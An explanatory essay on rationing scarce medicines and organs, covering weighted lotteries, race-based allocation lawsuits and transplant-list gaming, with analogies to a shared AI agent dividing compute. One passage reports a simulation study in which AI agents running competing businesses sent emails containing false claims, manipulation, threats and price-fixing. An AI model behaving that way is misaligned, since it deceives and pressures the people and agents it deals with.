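Every day the team received an automatic list of new COVID-19 patients and phoned their doctors to check who was eligible. Staff who couldn't see patients' demographic details then ran the draw. The University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020) calls for a computer to pick a number from 1 to 100 for each patient while two people watch. A patient with a 75% chance gets the drug if the number is 75 or lower. Each patient enters only once,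 so a longer stay in hospital doesn't bring more chances.

Drawing for each patient on arrival meant that nobody had to wait for a whole batch of patients, but it made the number of winners unpredictable. If 100 patients each have a 25% chance, 25 will win on average, but the number could easily be 18 or 32. UPMC set its odds slightly high so that none of the drug would go unused, and it ran out of the drug for the last three days of the shortage.

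The shortage lasted 24 days, with 55 courses for 93 eligible patients. Compared with an unweighted lottery, the weighting raised the average chance of receiving the drug from 47% to 60% for essential workers and from 48% to 57% for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. It lowered the average for patients near the end of life from 42% to 26%. Black and white patients received the drug at almost the same rate, 61% and 59%. With so few patients, these similar rates are weak evidence that the method would produce equal access elsewhere, but busy hospitals were able to run the lottery.

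The antibody lottery of December 2021 was simpler, with two entries for each patient from a disadvantaged neighbourhood and one for everyone else. Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 29% of the doses, compared with the 17% expected from an unweighted draw. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the antibody. Another 181 declined it, 86 never answered the phone, and others were ineligible. Three of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners.

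UPMC had tried to prevent this with 22 infusion centres, free transport for some patients and simply worded phone calls. Its lottery gave people a fair chance of an offer, but many had little reason to trust an unexpected call about a new drug. UPMC held another draw with each delivery, roughly every two weeks, and eventually offered the antibody to everyone in the highest-risk group.

### What a lottery can show about the drug

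When doctors give a drug to the sickest patients first, those patients may die more often than the rest even if the drug works. A lottery avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the drug. If the groups are large enough and the winners do better than the losers, the drug is probably the reason.

Measuring a drug's effect takes a little more care when the lottery is weighted. If essential workers get better odds and are also younger and more likely to survive anyway, a simple comparison of winners and losers makes the drug look better than it is. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only patients who had the same odds, or by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the probability of that patient's lottery result. A winner who had a 75% chance of winning then counts as 1/0.75 = 1.33 people, and a loser who had the same chance counts as 1/0.25 = 4.

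They should also compare everyone offered the drug with everyone not offered it, because people who accept an offer may differ from those who refuse. If 28% of winners take the drug and the winners' infection rate is one percentage point lower than the losers', the drug lowered the infection rate among those who took it by about 1/0.28 = 3.6 percentage points. This assumes that the losers couldn't get the drug elsewhere and that the offer itself didn't affect infections.

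The remdesivir lottery was too small to show whether the drug reduced deaths. If it had cut them from 15% to 10%, chance could still have moved the measured difference by about 14 percentage points either way in a group of 93. White and colleagues also reported only who received the drug. Larger lotteries can be informative. *Lottery or Triage?* notes that Oregon used one to allocate places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Economists later compared winners with losers to measure the insurance's effects.

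### The dispute over race

Pennsylvania didn't allow hospitals to consider race directly, so UPMC used neighbourhoods instead. Other states did consider race when new COVID-19 treatments ran short in late 2021. Lytle (2022), in *Litigation Challenges Prioritization of Race or Ethnicity in Allocating COVID-19 Therapies*, reports that guidance from the Food and Drug Administration had encouraged them to do so.

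New York State told doctors to sort COVID patients into five groups by age, vaccination and risk factors. It counted being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor, on the grounds that longstanding inequities had raised the risk of severe illness and death. Of two otherwise identical patients, the non-white one could therefore come first. Free Beacon's *Food and Drug Administration Guidance Drives Racial Rationing of COVID Drugs*, a critical article from a conservative outlet, reports that Minnesota used a points system, with two points for belonging to a racial minority and one for high blood pressure at 55 or over. The article also objects that neither state counted sex, although men were about 60% more likely than women to die of COVID.

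America First Legal, a conservative law firm, threatened to sue Minnesota and Utah, according to WPR. Minnesota stopped using race to ration COVID-19 antibody treatments on January 12, 2022, and gave priority to people who were pregnant or had weakened immune systems, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota removes race as factor in rationing COVID-19 antibody treatment* (2022). Utah dropped both race and sex from its criteria later that month, citing legal concerns. New state data had just shown a stronger link between race and serious illness, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah eliminates race and sex as factors in monoclonal antibody COVID treatments* (2022).

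Affordable Care Act Litigation's *COVID Risk Factors* lists three federal lawsuits against New York over its guidance. The state's main early defence was that the shortage had ended. Democracy Forward, a legal group that filed briefs supporting the guidance, stresses that the guidance was not binding and that race was only one consideration. Courts dismissed two of the suits. In one, *Roberts v. Bassett*, the two plaintiffs had not caught COVID-19 during the shortage, and an appeals court held in November 2022 that they had suffered no actual or imminent injury.

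The plaintiffs' lawyers objected in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023) that this made such rules almost impossible to challenge, because patients must start the antiviral pills within five days of their first symptoms and no court moves that fast. The U.S. Supreme Court (2023) declined to hear the case, although a statement issued with its decision repeated an appeals judge's remark that such policies raised "portentous legal issues." As with Germany's triage law, the case ended without a ruling on whether the criteria themselves were lawful.

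As the lawyers pointed out, a shortage that lasts a few weeks will usually end before a judge can examine the rules, so any serious review has to happen before the shortage begins.

Neighbourhood is a legally safer measure than race and is closer to some of the causes of higher risk, such as crowded housing, but it only partly substitutes for race. In the antibody lottery, 45% of eligible Black patients lived in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, compared with 14% of white patients, so more than half of eligible Black patients got no extra entry. The weighting raised Black patients' share of the offers from an expected 7.1% to 9.1%.

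### For and against chance

The main argument for a lottery is that people with equal claims should have equal chances. If two patients need a drug equally and would benefit equally, giving it to either one for any other reason treats the other unfairly. A lottery also fits the AMA's guidance, which asks doctors to use medical criteria when patients differ substantially and an "objective, flexible, transparent mechanism" when they don't.

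A lottery is also hard to influence by lobbying. A hospital donor can ask the director for a place near the front of a queue, but a request can't change a random draw. People can still argue about who enters and with what odds, so UPMC banned special exceptions for lower-risk patients. A lottery can also leave everyone some hope, including patients whom a strict ranking would never reach.

A lottery that gives everyone a chance can save fewer years of life. *Complete Lives in the Balance* (Kerstein and Bognar, 2010) discusses Persad and colleagues' suggestion that lotteries could give everyone some chance of being saved. That suggestion seems to allow a draw for one organ between a 20-year-old who would gain 30 years and a 70-year-old who would gain five, with a very slight chance for the older patient. If the older patient wins, the hospital has given up 25 years of life so that both patients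 could have a chance.

A lottery ignores information about who would benefit most. Suppose there are ten doses for 20 patients, and the drug would raise the chance of survival by eight percentage points for half of them and by two points for the other half. Treating the first half saves 0.8 lives on average, while an even lottery saves 0.5. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (2020) cites a study that found a similar trade-off, in which random selection was fairer but less efficient than treating the least serious cases first. Better forecasts of who would benefit would increase the number of lives lost by using a lottery. *A Machine Learning Method for Allocating Scarce COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibodies* (Xiao, Molina and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to choose patients by algorithm instead.

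How much a lottery loses depends on how good the forecast is. If doctors can't tell which ten patients would gain eight points, ranking patients saves about 0.5 lives, the same as a lottery. SOFA scores predicted survival barely better than a coin toss for COVID-19 patients on life support, so a lottery would have lost very little by ignoring them.

In the cancer-drug shortage of 2023, doctors did have useful information about which patients stood to benefit most. An Indian factory that made much of America's cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, stopped production after a failed inspection, and a related drug, carboplatin, also ran short. Hospitals rounded doses to avoid wasting part of a vial, lengthened the gaps between treatments where that was safe, and switched patients to other effective drugs. Where they still had to choose, many put patients with curable cancers ahead of those whose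 disease the drug could only delay. A lottery between those two groups would have been hard to defend, though hospitals could have used one within either group.

Critics also worry that a lottery lets officials avoid a judgement they ought to make, and committees are tempted to do so. Pathak and colleagues describe Massachusetts guidelines that promised essential workers "heightened priority" without explaining what it meant. An even lottery would also have let officials avoid deciding how much priority those workers should get. This criticism applies less to a weighted lottery, because someone has to decide that a bus driver deserves 25% better odds and publish the figure. But the arithmetic can't show why the figure should be 25% rather than 50%.

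Narrowing the eligibility rules until demand matches supply can hide a judgement too. *Implementation of an Approach to Equitable Allocation of SARS-CoV-2 Monoclonal Antibodies* recommends this for protective antibodies, and recommends loosening the rules as supply grows. This works well if the excluded patients are at lower risk. If the line falls between patients who are nearly the same, those just outside it have no chance of getting the medicine, and a lottery would be fairer to them.

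### When an AI agent should use a reserve or a lottery

An AI agent should reserve capacity when scoring every request on one scale would keep shutting out the same people. Suppose a sales team always has urgent deadlines and takes all ten of a shared agent's daily hours, so a two-person research team never gets a turn. Raising the researchers' scores might do nothing for them or put them ahead of everyone. Reserving two hours a day for them has a predictable effect, and the agent can release any unclaimed time.

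The people who set up the reserve need to tell the agent which hours to fill first. If they only want to protect the researchers from being shut out, it should fill the reserve first. If they want the researchers to have two hours on top of whatever they win in open competition, it should fill the reserve last.

Lotteries work well when a resource can't be divided and the agent can't reliably rank the claims to it. If its forecasts are usually wrong by ten points, a four-point gap between two jobs is a poor reason to choose one over the other. A draw would suit the two colleagues who need six and five of the last eight hours of compute, as long as the agent first asks what each would lose by waiting. Asking takes little effort, and the answers may show that the claims aren't equal. If the agent has some evidence for one job but not enough to decide, it could give that job better odds.

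Taking turns is usually better than drawing lots for conflicts that come up every day. If two colleagues drew lots each morning for a working week, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that one of them lost all five draws. Alternating gives them equal shares without that risk.

The agent should announce the odds before the draw, use an ordinary random number generator and keep a record of the result. A language model that names a "random" winner itself may favour certain names or positions on a list, and the loser couldn't check whether it had. The agent shouldn't draw again when someone complains, or the most persistent colleague will get the most chances.

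## How claimants and their advocates game the rules

Gaming a rule means changing what one reports or does to gain priority when the need the rule is supposed to measure hasn't changed. For example, a colleague might complain until the agent draws the lottery again. Some transplant doctors have reported false data, some have chosen treatments that bring a higher rank, and some have kept places in the queue for patients who couldn't accept an organ yet. Most seem to have been acting as advocates for their own patients, so telling doctors to be loyal to their patients won't prevent gaming.

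### False dialysis reports at Göttingen

In 2010 and 2011, a surgeon at the university hospital in Göttingen, Germany, arranged for false reports that six liver patients had received dialysis. Eurotransplant, the foundation that allocates organs in Germany and seven other countries, ranked most liver patients by the original MELD score. Dialysis cleans the blood, which makes failing kidneys look healthier on a blood test. To correct for this, Eurotransplant set a patient's creatinine to the maximum of 4.0 after two dialysis sessions in the week before the test, whatever the laboratory had measured. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) describes this rule in its final judgment in the case, *Versuchter Totschlag und/oder versuchte Körperverletzung* (2017).

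Creatinine enters the original formula as 9.57 × ln(creatinine). A true value of 1.0 adds nothing, because ln(1) is 0. A value of 4.0 adds:

9.57 × ln(4) = 9.57 × 1.386 ≈ 13.3 points

A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 2 and a creatinine of 1.0 has a true MELD score of 19, which the false report raises to 33. A patient whose creatinine was already 2.0 would gain only 6.6 points, so the false report helped patients with healthy kidneys most. MELD 3.0 caps creatinine at 3, but raising it from 1 to 3 still adds about 12 points if the patient's albumin is normal.

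An independent commission then examined the 2010 and 2011 transplants at all 24 German liver programmes. According to *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, a summary by the German bioethics centre DRZE, the commission found serious violations at Göttingen, Leipzig, Münster and one Munich hospital. The false entries covered laboratory results as well as dialysis.

In *The Silence of Organizations* (2021), Zeier, who heads kidney medicine at Heidelberg's university hospital, blames the shortage of organs first, then competition between centres and a hierarchy in which staff obeyed the head of department over the official rules. Money was rarely a motive. Treating doctors could enter data in Eurotransplant's database themselves, and no outside body checked them. Rumours had circulated at professional meetings for a year or two before the scandal became public.

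Prosecutors charged the surgeon with 11 counts of attempted manslaughter, arguing that patients pushed down the list might have died. They also brought three counts of bodily harm resulting in death, for transplants they considered medically unjustified, and asked for eight years in prison. The regional court acquitted the surgeon on all counts in May 2015, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

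The false reports were proven, but the intent to kill or injure was not. The surgeon knew that a patient who missed out on a liver might die, but trusted that anyone with such a high score would soon get another offer. No one could predict what would happen to patients further down the list, partly because hospitals refused so many livers. Two other counts concerned patients with alcohol-related liver disease whom the surgeon had listed before they had gone six months without drinking. The BGH held that breaking this rule couldn't be a crime, because it came from the German Medical Association and the law had given the association no clear instructions on the matter. In 2019 a court awarded the surgeon €1.2 million in damages after almost a year in custody, which had cost him a job in Jordan, according to DW's *Doctor acquitted in transplant scandal gets €1 million* (2019).

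In 2013, parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, for a doctor to deliberately falsify a patient's health data to favour them on the waiting list. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the doctor accepted someone else's death.

Germany also changed who handles the data. Treating doctors no longer have access to the database, and in most centres transplant coordinators make the entries, according to Zeier. More than one person has to check each step. Since 2012 inspectors have visited every centre regularly, whether or not they suspect manipulation. Verrel (2020), in *Manipulation of medical patient data in organ transplantation as attempted homicide?*, attributes both these inspections and a sharp drop in organ donation to the scandal. The inspections probably matter more than the new division of labour, since a coordinator can copy a false dialysis record without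 knowing it is false.

### Heart treatments that bring a higher rank

Gaming is much harder to prove when it involves no lie. If a doctor puts a balloon pump in a patient who could have managed with drugs, the pump is real, the patient is ill, and another doctor might have made the same choice for medical reasons.

A transplant network ethics paper, quoted at length in the blog post *manipulation by doctors of organ* (2018), describes how heart patients could once reach the top tier if they had a catheter in the artery to the lungs and a continuous drip of heart drugs. Catheter use rose quickly once it brought priority, although the risk of complications normally rules out routine use. Damaged blood vessels then became a major reason for requesting an exception to keep a patient in the top tier, and the overuse of catheters had presumably caused much of that damage.

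A balloon pump sits in the main artery and helps the heart move blood. The 2018 heart policy put patients with one in status 2, just above those on high-dose heart drugs. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that the use of balloon pumps to keep patients going until a transplant then rose by more than 300%. Some increase was inevitable, because the policy was meant to prioritize the sickest patients and many of them were already on pumps. The dispute is over how many of the extra pumps went to patients who would otherwise have had drugs.

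The best evidence of gaming comes from the patients the pump helps least. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic* (Chouairi, Mullan and colleagues, 2021) covers people with stiff heart muscle, thickened heart muscle or a heart defect from birth.

| Condition | On a balloon pump at transplant, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stiff heart muscle | 9.9% | 31.0% |
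| Thickened heart muscle | 9.4% | 25.2% |
| Heart defect from birth | 6.4% | 15.7% |

Most of these patients joined the list in status 4 but had reached status 2 by transplant. Chouairi and colleagues suggest that the higher status may explain the extra pumps more than any medical benefit does. James and Smith describe a study of 3,638 status 2 patients, in which those with balloon pumps were about as likely to die or deteriorate while waiting as status 3 patients on high-dose drugs. If so, patients with pumps were ranked higher than these status 3 patients without being in greater danger.

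James and Smith cite research in which patients with pumps had much the same characteristics before and after the change, and take this as reassurance that doctors weren't gaming the system. The finding shows that doctors hadn't begun giving pumps to obviously healthier people. But if the patients were just as sick as before and three times as many had pumps, doctors must previously have treated many similar patients some other way. The policy's medical threshold, which includes low blood pressure and weak blood flow, does rule out the most blatant cases.

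Defenders of the policy can also point to its results. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared urgent heart patients from 2014–2018 with those from 2019–2023, excluding anyone on ECMO.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Died or deteriorated within a year of listing | 19% | 7% |
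| Median wait of those who got a heart | 71 days | 19 days |
| On a balloon pump at transplant | 12% | 42% |
| Alive three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

These results are good but inconclusive, because doctors can move a patient into the urgent group by changing the treatment, and adding healthier patients lowers the group's death rate without saving anybody. If 19 of 100 urgent patients die and doctors add 100 healthier ones, of whom three die, the rate falls from 19% to 11%. White and colleagues argue that the later patients were sicker, but their evidence is largely that more of them were on pumps and heart drugs. Median blood flow from the heart at listing was 4 litres a minute in both periods, and the share on a ventilator fell from 7% to 2%.

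The study also didn't adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. Surgeons had more donor hearts in the later period and better ways to preserve them. The policy probably sped up transplants for very sick people, and doctors probably also used some pumps mainly to raise a patient's rank. Using pumps this way hurts patients in lower statuses whose doctors don't do it.

### When intensive care stopped counting

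US liver allocation offers a cleaner test, because a reform ended the reward for putting patients in intensive care. Before March 2002, a liver patient in intensive care ranked above every local patient outside it. MELD, a score based on blood tests, then replaced this rule. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* compares the year before the change with the year after. The share of recipients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average recipient's MELD score rose from 18.3 to 20.0. Sicker patients should need intensive care more often, so hospitals had evidently been putting some patients there to gain them priority.

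The fall was steepest where hospitals competed for the same livers.

| Local area | Recipients from intensive care, before | After | Their average MELD, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transplant centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 26.0 | 31.3 |

A hospital with no local rival had little reason to game the rule, since the next local liver would usually go to one of its own patients anyway. In Chicago, several hospitals competed for livers. According to press reports that Snyder cites, some University of Illinois patients listed as being in intensive care spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when a liver became available. The university eventually paid a $2 million fine.

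Snyder found no evidence that the gaming sent livers to the wrong people. If it had been putting healthier patients first, recipients should have become sicker in competitive areas than elsewhere after the reform, but they did not. Each hospital had apparently moved its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the moves cancelled out. The hospitals still wasted expensive beds, and none could safely stop alone because its patients would have dropped behind everyone else's. An average could also hide patients who missed out on a liver because their doctor was more scrupulous.

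Blood tests are harder to manipulate than admissions, and the reform worked. But the surgeon at Göttingen later exploited the one part of the MELD calculation that still depended on a reported treatment.

### Accepting only 98-year-old donors

In October 2025, HRSA learned that a member of the transplant network had found four of its heart patients registered to accept only donors aged 98 or 99. The patients were on the active list but would never get an offer. In a letter to the network's president that December, HRSA (2025) reported more than 700 active registrations with the same age range at 16 centres during 2024 and 2025.

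The idea came from the network itself, which told hospitals in April 2020 that some patients might be better off without a transplant during the COVID-19 outbreak. Hospitals could make those patients inactive, or keep them active and block all offers by setting the accepted donor age to between 98 and 99. The advice stayed on the network's website until at least September 2024. When a network committee investigated that year, five of the nine member centres it reviewed cited the advice. All the centres said they had blocked offers on purpose so that patients would gain waiting time while they were unable to have surgery.

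At least one centre harmed patients by blocking offers this way. Some of its patients had developed another illness and needed what should have been a brief check-up. The centre relied on regular audits to find anyone still blocked, but the audits lapsed while a staff member was on leave, and two patients went without offers for longer than intended. HRSA also found 104 registrations with other suspicious limits, such as adults registered to accept only donors under 20, though some of these may be typing errors.

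The centres' motive is understandable, since a patient who has pneumonia for a month still needs a new heart as much as before, and it seems harsh to take away their place. But where waiting time breaks ties, that month could put them ahead of a patient who was ready for surgery throughout. HRSA asked the network to decide when, if ever, patients should gain waiting time without receiving offers, and to consider a separate status for them. It also suggested software limits and warnings for implausible entries. An open rule allowing this in some cases seems better than a ban, because hospitals could protect a patient's place without entering a fictitious preference that someone has to remember to remove.

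### Gibbard's theorem

An agent that asks its users what they prefer can't check their answers the way a hospital can repeat a blood test, because nobody can measure directly how much a person wants something. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that under any fixed rule a group uses to choose among three or more outcomes, somebody can sometimes do better by misstating what they want, provided that members may have any preferences and no one person always gets their way. A rule under which nobody can ever gain this way is called strategy-proof.

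Suppose five colleagues vote on which of three projects a shared agent should work on over the weekend. Two vote for project X and two for project Y. The fifth likes Z best, then Y, then X. An honest vote for Z leaves X and Y tied, and a coin toss may pick X. A vote for Y makes Y win, so the fifth is better off lying. Another voting method would fix this case but reward lying in some other one.

In 1978 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it picks at random among rules where one person decides and rules with only two possible outcomes. For example, the colleagues could draw a name and let that person choose. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the choice would ignore what the other four want.

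The theorem doesn't show that people will lie often, or that they will know when lying would help them. It concerns preferences, which are private, so a rule based on checkable facts, like the lung score, may avoid the problem.

### Why costly actions reveal more than words

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger et al., 2020) applies Gibbard's theorem to AI. In an ordinary assistance game, an agent learns what one person wants by watching what they do, so that person has good reason to teach it well. With several principals, the agent learns from all of them and then does whatever gives them the most value in total, so each can gain by exaggerating to pull the compromise towards what they want. For one common learning method, a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading behaviour, so computational difficulty doesn't prevent manipulation.

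Their solution is to learn from actions that matter to the person anyway. Each principal then chooses an action to maximise:

β × (value of my own action) + (value of what the agent does afterwards)

The number β is the weight that people put on their own action compared with the agent's. When β is 0, as with a typed request, people lose nothing by lying. Suppose that people rate every option with a whole number from 0 to 5, and that they and the agent each act once. Someone who picks anything but their true favourite loses at least 1 point on their own action, or at least β points after weighting. They can gain at most 5 points by misleading the agent. If β is above 5, nobody can gain overall by lying, whatever the others do.

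If a person's two best options are almost equal, they lose very little by pretending, and β has to be much larger to stop them. Smaller losses still deter some strategic voting. In a vote among three people on three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically if only the result matters to them, but the share falls to a ninth if their own action matters as much as the result. An earlier paper of the same name, by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), calls this voting by demonstrating instead of announcing.

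Actions are also limited evidence, because they usually reveal only a person's favourite. Suppose one colleague values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither colleague would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the agent could reward people only the first time they pick each option, so that they move on to their next favourite and reveal more of their preferences.

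Having a balloon pump inserted is unpleasant and risky, but a new heart is worth so much that patients in very different condition will accept the pump to get one. The burden would discourage patients who don't need the pump only if it outweighed the value of a heart, and no humane hospital could make it that severe. A modest burden may be enough to deter false claims when the prize is a few hours of compute.

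### Urgent requests, split jobs and extra agents

People who share an AI agent can imitate all three kinds of medical gaming, usually with less effort. Someone can mark a routine job "urgent" in a second. If the agent runs short jobs first, someone can split a six-hour job into six one-hour pieces and move ahead of a colleague's two-hour job. Each piece is real work, just as the balloon pump is real treatment, but the job was split only because of the rule. Someone else can submit an empty job on Monday to hold a place for work that won't be ready until Thursday.

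Sending several agents is a newer trick. Suppose three colleagues each have a personal agent, and an allocator divides 12 hours of compute equally among the agents that ask. Each colleague gets four hours. If one of them sends three agents, the 12 hours are split five ways, so that colleague gets 7.2 hours and the others get 2.4 each. When the others do the same, there are nine agents and everyone is back to four hours, but they have wasted effort, as the hospitals did when they filled their intensive-care beds. The allocator can prevent this by counting people instead of agents or requests, as long as it knows which agents belong to whom. That is much harder to establish on a public service where anyone can open a new account.

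In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and pranksters taught it racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters used both extreme messages and huge numbers of them. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for the sender.

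Personal agents may also misstate things without being told to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 simulated years in which AI agents ran competing vending-machine businesses. The agents' instructions told them to make a profit and mentioned neither honesty nor deception. Of the 2,583 emails the agents sent each other, 12.6% contained false factual claims, manipulation (including artificial urgency), threats or attempts to fix prices.

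Agents that were short of stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a competitor a misaligned email. If the normal rate were 12%, that would raise it to about 18%. The odds were also 1.65 times as high when the agent had received a misaligned email from that competitor. Doctors feel similar pressure to copy rivals who game the waiting list.

The finding about low stock is tentative. An AI model classified the emails, and when models from two other companies classified them, the effect shrank to 1.36 and 1.31 and was no longer statistically significant. Falling revenue had no clear effect. The study can't show that shortage caused the messages, and it doesn't show that the agents meant to deceive. About two-thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries, but the agents' recorded reasoning almost never confirmed an intention to lie in those cases.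 Often they hadn't checked. The agents were also trading with rivals rather than asking a common allocator for a share. But an allocator that believes a false deadline makes the same mistake whether the agent lied or was careless, so it should check claims either way.

### Choosing a remedy

Penalties work only if someone is likely to catch the lie. Suppose a false claim gains *G* hours of compute, an audit catches it with probability *p*, and a user who is caught loses the gain and pays a further *F* hours. Lying stops paying when:

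*F* > *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If a false claim gains two hours and has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the penalty has to exceed 18 hours to deter it. If audits catch half of all false claims, a penalty above two hours is enough. Before 2012, German liver programmes had no outside inspectors, so the chance of discovery was close to zero and hardly any penalty could have deterred a confident surgeon. An AI agent can easily check every claimed deadline against the project calendar, whereas no transplant inspector could check every dialysis session.

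The acquittal at Göttingen also shows that the penalty should be for making a false claim, not for the harm it causes. A user who invents a deadline harms the person whose task would have run next, but it may be impossible to show who that was or what they lost. A rule against false deadlines doesn't require that proof, provided that users know about the rule beforehand. It should distinguish lies from mistakes, since Li and colleagues found many errors without evident intent. Correcting the record and taking back the extra hours is enough for a first mistake, since a harsh penalty would make careful people afraid to report real emergencies.

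Inputs that are hard to fake have the best record because they make most policing unnecessary. MELD cut intensive-care use within a year without anyone having to prove that a particular admission was dishonest. According to James and Smith, the heart committee considered a similar score but dropped it because it would take too long to develop and the technology for supporting patients was changing too fast. A shared agent could measure how long a user's past jobs took and read deadlines directly from a project system, which would give personal agents fewer chances to misreport them. But some real needs leave no such record. For example, a colleague whose client is about to leave may have only a worried phone call as evidence.

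A signal that requires a sacrifice is useful in exactly that case. The agent could let people mark any job as urgent, but deduct two hours from their allowance for next week each time they do. Someone who would otherwise lose a client will give up the hours, but someone who is merely impatient probably won't. Unlike a balloon pump or a night in intensive care, the deduction wastes nothing, because other people can use the two hours. It works fairly only if everyone starts with a similar allowance. If a director has 100 hours a week and an analyst has ten, two hours is a fifth of the analyst's allowance but only 2% of the director's, so the director will mark every job as urgent.

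## Exceptions, appeals and skipped patients

A colleague whose client is about to leave may have an urgent job but no record to prove it. Transplant patients have a similar problem when their score leaves out the condition most likely to kill them. MELD doesn't account for tumour growth, so someone with liver cancer may score only 10 when the cancer is almost too large for a transplant to cure. The US network gives such patients exception points, which replace the calculated score with a higher one.

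For common conditions, the network uses a formula to set the patient's score. An adult whose liver cancer is within set size limits normally waits six months, then gets three points fewer than the median score at which recent patients received livers. If that median is 28, a patient with a score of 10 moves to 25. For rarer conditions, the hospital describes the case and a review board of transplant professionals votes on it. The hospital can appeal if the board refuses.

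Until 2019, 11 regional boards decided exception requests for liver patients. They approved similar requests at different rates, so a patient's rank depended partly on where the hospital was. The network replaced them with one national board and written guidance. Exceptions can also be too generous. For years, patients with exception points for liver cancer were more likely to get a liver than patients whose blood tests gave them the same score. The network reduced this advantage several times.

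An allocation rule can stop working when the equipment it depends on runs short. A child's priority for a heart transplant can depend on being on a temporary pump, and those pumps were in short supply in 2025. HRSA's *September 2025 Update* (2025) lists a proposal to change the guidance on exception requests for children because of the shortage. Without an exception, a child could lose priority because the hospital had run out of pumps.

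### Sarah Murnaghan and the age rule for lungs

In spring 2013 Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was close to death in a Philadelphia hospital. The US transplant network ranked lung patients aged 12 and over by urgency and expected benefit. It offered adult donors' lungs to younger children only after those older patients in the area had turned them down. Younger children had priority for lungs from child donors, but those are rare.

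Her parents campaigned publicly and asked the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to set the rule aside. Sebelius refused, saying that other patients were just as ill and that no individual should pick who lives. The parents sued, and on June 5 a federal judge temporarily stopped the network from applying the age rule to Sarah. The judge soon did the same for an 11-year-old at Sarah's hospital. On June 10 the network's executive committee let any hospital ask a review board to rank a child under 12 with the older patients. Sarah received adult lungs two days later. They failed, and she had a second transplant within days. She went home that August. The network made the review option permanent in 2014.

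Critics of the court order argued that the judge had heard from one family but not from the patients who would lose those lungs. Most patients have no lawyer or press coverage. The network also had reasons to treat young children separately, because surgeons often have to trim adult lungs to fit them and there were too few young patients to test the adult score properly. The family's defenders replied that the rule put an arbitrary age cutoff ahead of medical urgency, and that nobody would have reconsidered it in time without a lawsuit.

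The rule deserved a review, but an order that names one child is a poor way to correct it. The committee's version was better because it covered every child in the same position, including those whose parents never spoke to a reporter.

### How patients get skipped

Review boards and courts change a patient's rank openly, but since 2020 far more patients have lost their place without a hearing, after the computer had ranked them. Normally the procurement organisation works down the match run, the computer's ranked list of patients, and each team that refuses an offer enters a reason, such as the donor's age or the organ's size. To skip patients, the organisation stops following the list, enters a bypass code for those it passes over, and calls a hospital it expects to accept.

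That call is often an "open offer", which lets the hospital give the organ to any of its patients. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines an allocation as out of sequence when an organisation departs from the ranking in a way the network's policy doesn't allow. Moving to the next patient after a refusal is normal and doesn't count.

*Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times article republished by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, investigates the practice. Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan, had waited nearly a decade for a kidney because his antibodies would attack almost any donor's. In April 2024 an excellent match became available in Texas. A hospital in Illinois had first claim on it for a patient who needed several organs, but that operation fell through, and Marcus was next. His surgeon had already offered to collect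 the kidney, which had been outside the donor's body for only ten hours and could last up to 48. The Texas organisation instead gave the Illinois hospital an open offer, and the kidney went to a man 3,557 places further down the list who had waited less than six months.

The Times found that nearly 20% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024 skipped patients, about six times the share a few years earlier. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after getting near the top of a list and being passed over. Their doctors never got to decide whether to accept the organs, though some might have refused them.

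The growth began when regulators moved in 2020 to grade procurement organisations on their results and, from 2026, to drop the worst performers. The organisations recovered more organs, including some from older and sicker donors, and needed to place them quickly. Open offers also saved them money, because the receiving hospital pays a fixed fee however much staff time the search takes. One organisation, in St. Louis, required an open offer once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight hours and later to six.

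Hospitals also had reasons to want open offers. Regulators and insurers judge them partly by how many patients survive the first year after a transplant, which favours healthier recipients. At least 16 hospitals kept "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer came in. About 80% of donated hearts in recent years went to people sick enough to be in hospital, but the share was under 40% when organisations skipped the waiting list. The network's oversight committee closed more than 99.5% of the cases it reviewed without action.

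### Were the skipped organs hard to place?

Procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs. Hospitals refuse many offers, and a kidney deteriorates while one doctor after another considers it. Neergaard (2026) reports in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time. In its formal response to the government, OPTN (2025) described skipping as an attempt to reduce this waste. It complained that another federal agency was pushing organisations to pursue difficult donors, and cited research in which the organisations that skipped most also handled more low-quality kidneys.

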